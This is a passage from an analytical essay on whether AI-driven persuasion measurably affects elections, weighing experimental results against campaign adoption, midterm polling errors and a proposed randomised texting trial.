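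Tadepalli attributes the gap between experimental and real-world results to the conditions of the experiments. Participants agree to give the AI their attention, let it write long paragraphs, and trust it by default. He also suspects that volunteers hold their beliefs loosely. This last point is the weakest, because AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among participants who initially disagreed with it. The point about attention is much stronger, and the low reply rates directly support it.

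One answer to him is that campaigns have hardly begun using AI to persuade voters. When AAPC (2026), the trade association for American political consultants, asked members how AI had helped them most, 37% said summarising or analysing large amounts of text, up from 24% a year earlier. The share who said writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals fell from 26% to 20%. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides texting tools to progressive campaigns, told OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that the risks outweigh the benefits. He said a chatbot might give false information, or someone might coax it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

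Slow adoption is some evidence that AI persuasion isn't very powerful, since campaigns that badly want to win would normally rush to buy a very powerful tool. But political professionals are poor judges of which messages persuade, so they could overlook a good method for years. They may also think that cutting the cost per vote by a quarter to a half is not worth the risk of a scandal.

A second reply is that people are using the models badly. Campaigns spent most of their AI money on video, where AI has no known persuasive advantage, and many of the videos were jokes made to be shared. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* warns that such ads might backfire. Linch thinks today's models may be more persuasive than experiments or real-world use have shown, but still gives more weight to their modest effects in the world than to their success in the laboratory.

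The third possibility is that effects exist but nobody can detect them. During the 2024 election, Brookings and several other organisations tried to track AI content, and four of their databases each held fewer than 100 examples. Private chats leave even less trace than ads. This argument is hard to refute, but someone could make it just as easily if AI had no effect at all. It is also less plausible for a transformation of politics, which people would probably notice, than for a shift of a tenth of a point.

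If slow adoption has limited AI's effect on elections, that effect should grow over the next few elections as campaigns buy better tools and learn to use them. But if the limit is how little attention people give to campaign messages, reply rates will stay near 1 or 2% however capable the models become, and whoever runs the chatbots that people choose to consult will have most of the influence.

### Why election results cannot settle it

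Tadepalli's broadest evidence is the midterm result. Republicans paid for most of the AI messages, so he argues that if the messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

That rules out a huge effect, but not much else. Sponsors had already spent nearly $80 million by early September, so later polls would already have reflected any opinions those ads had changed. Polls can also be wrong for other reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

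The likely effect is also small compared with the polling error. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, a Senate campaign gained one vote for every $200 of television advertising. At that price, $187 million buys about 935,000 votes, or 0.85% of the total if 110 million people voted, roughly as many as in recent midterms. If AI had made the ads 50% more effective, it would have added about 0.4 percentage points, a tenth of the polling error. The money went to particular races, so the effect could have been larger there, but those races also had their own candidates, scandals and opposing ads.

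A campaign that texts voters could get a much better answer by randomising. Comparing everyone texted with everyone not texted would be wasteful because most people ignore the message. If individual answers typically lie 30 points from the average, the margin of error would be as large as the expected effect of 0.22 percentage points, even with 143,000 survey answers in each group.

It would be far more efficient to send everyone the same opening message and randomise only those who reply. Half would talk to a chatbot that argues for the candidate, and half to one that explains how and where to vote. With 10,000 repliers, as in Wisconsin, and one in ten answering a survey after the election, each group would have 500 respondents and the margin of error would be about 3.7 pp. That is enough to detect a 13 pp effect easily and a 4 pp effect only just. The campaign could also check public records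 to see who had voted. If the test succeeded, though, the campaign would have good reason to keep the result from its opponents.
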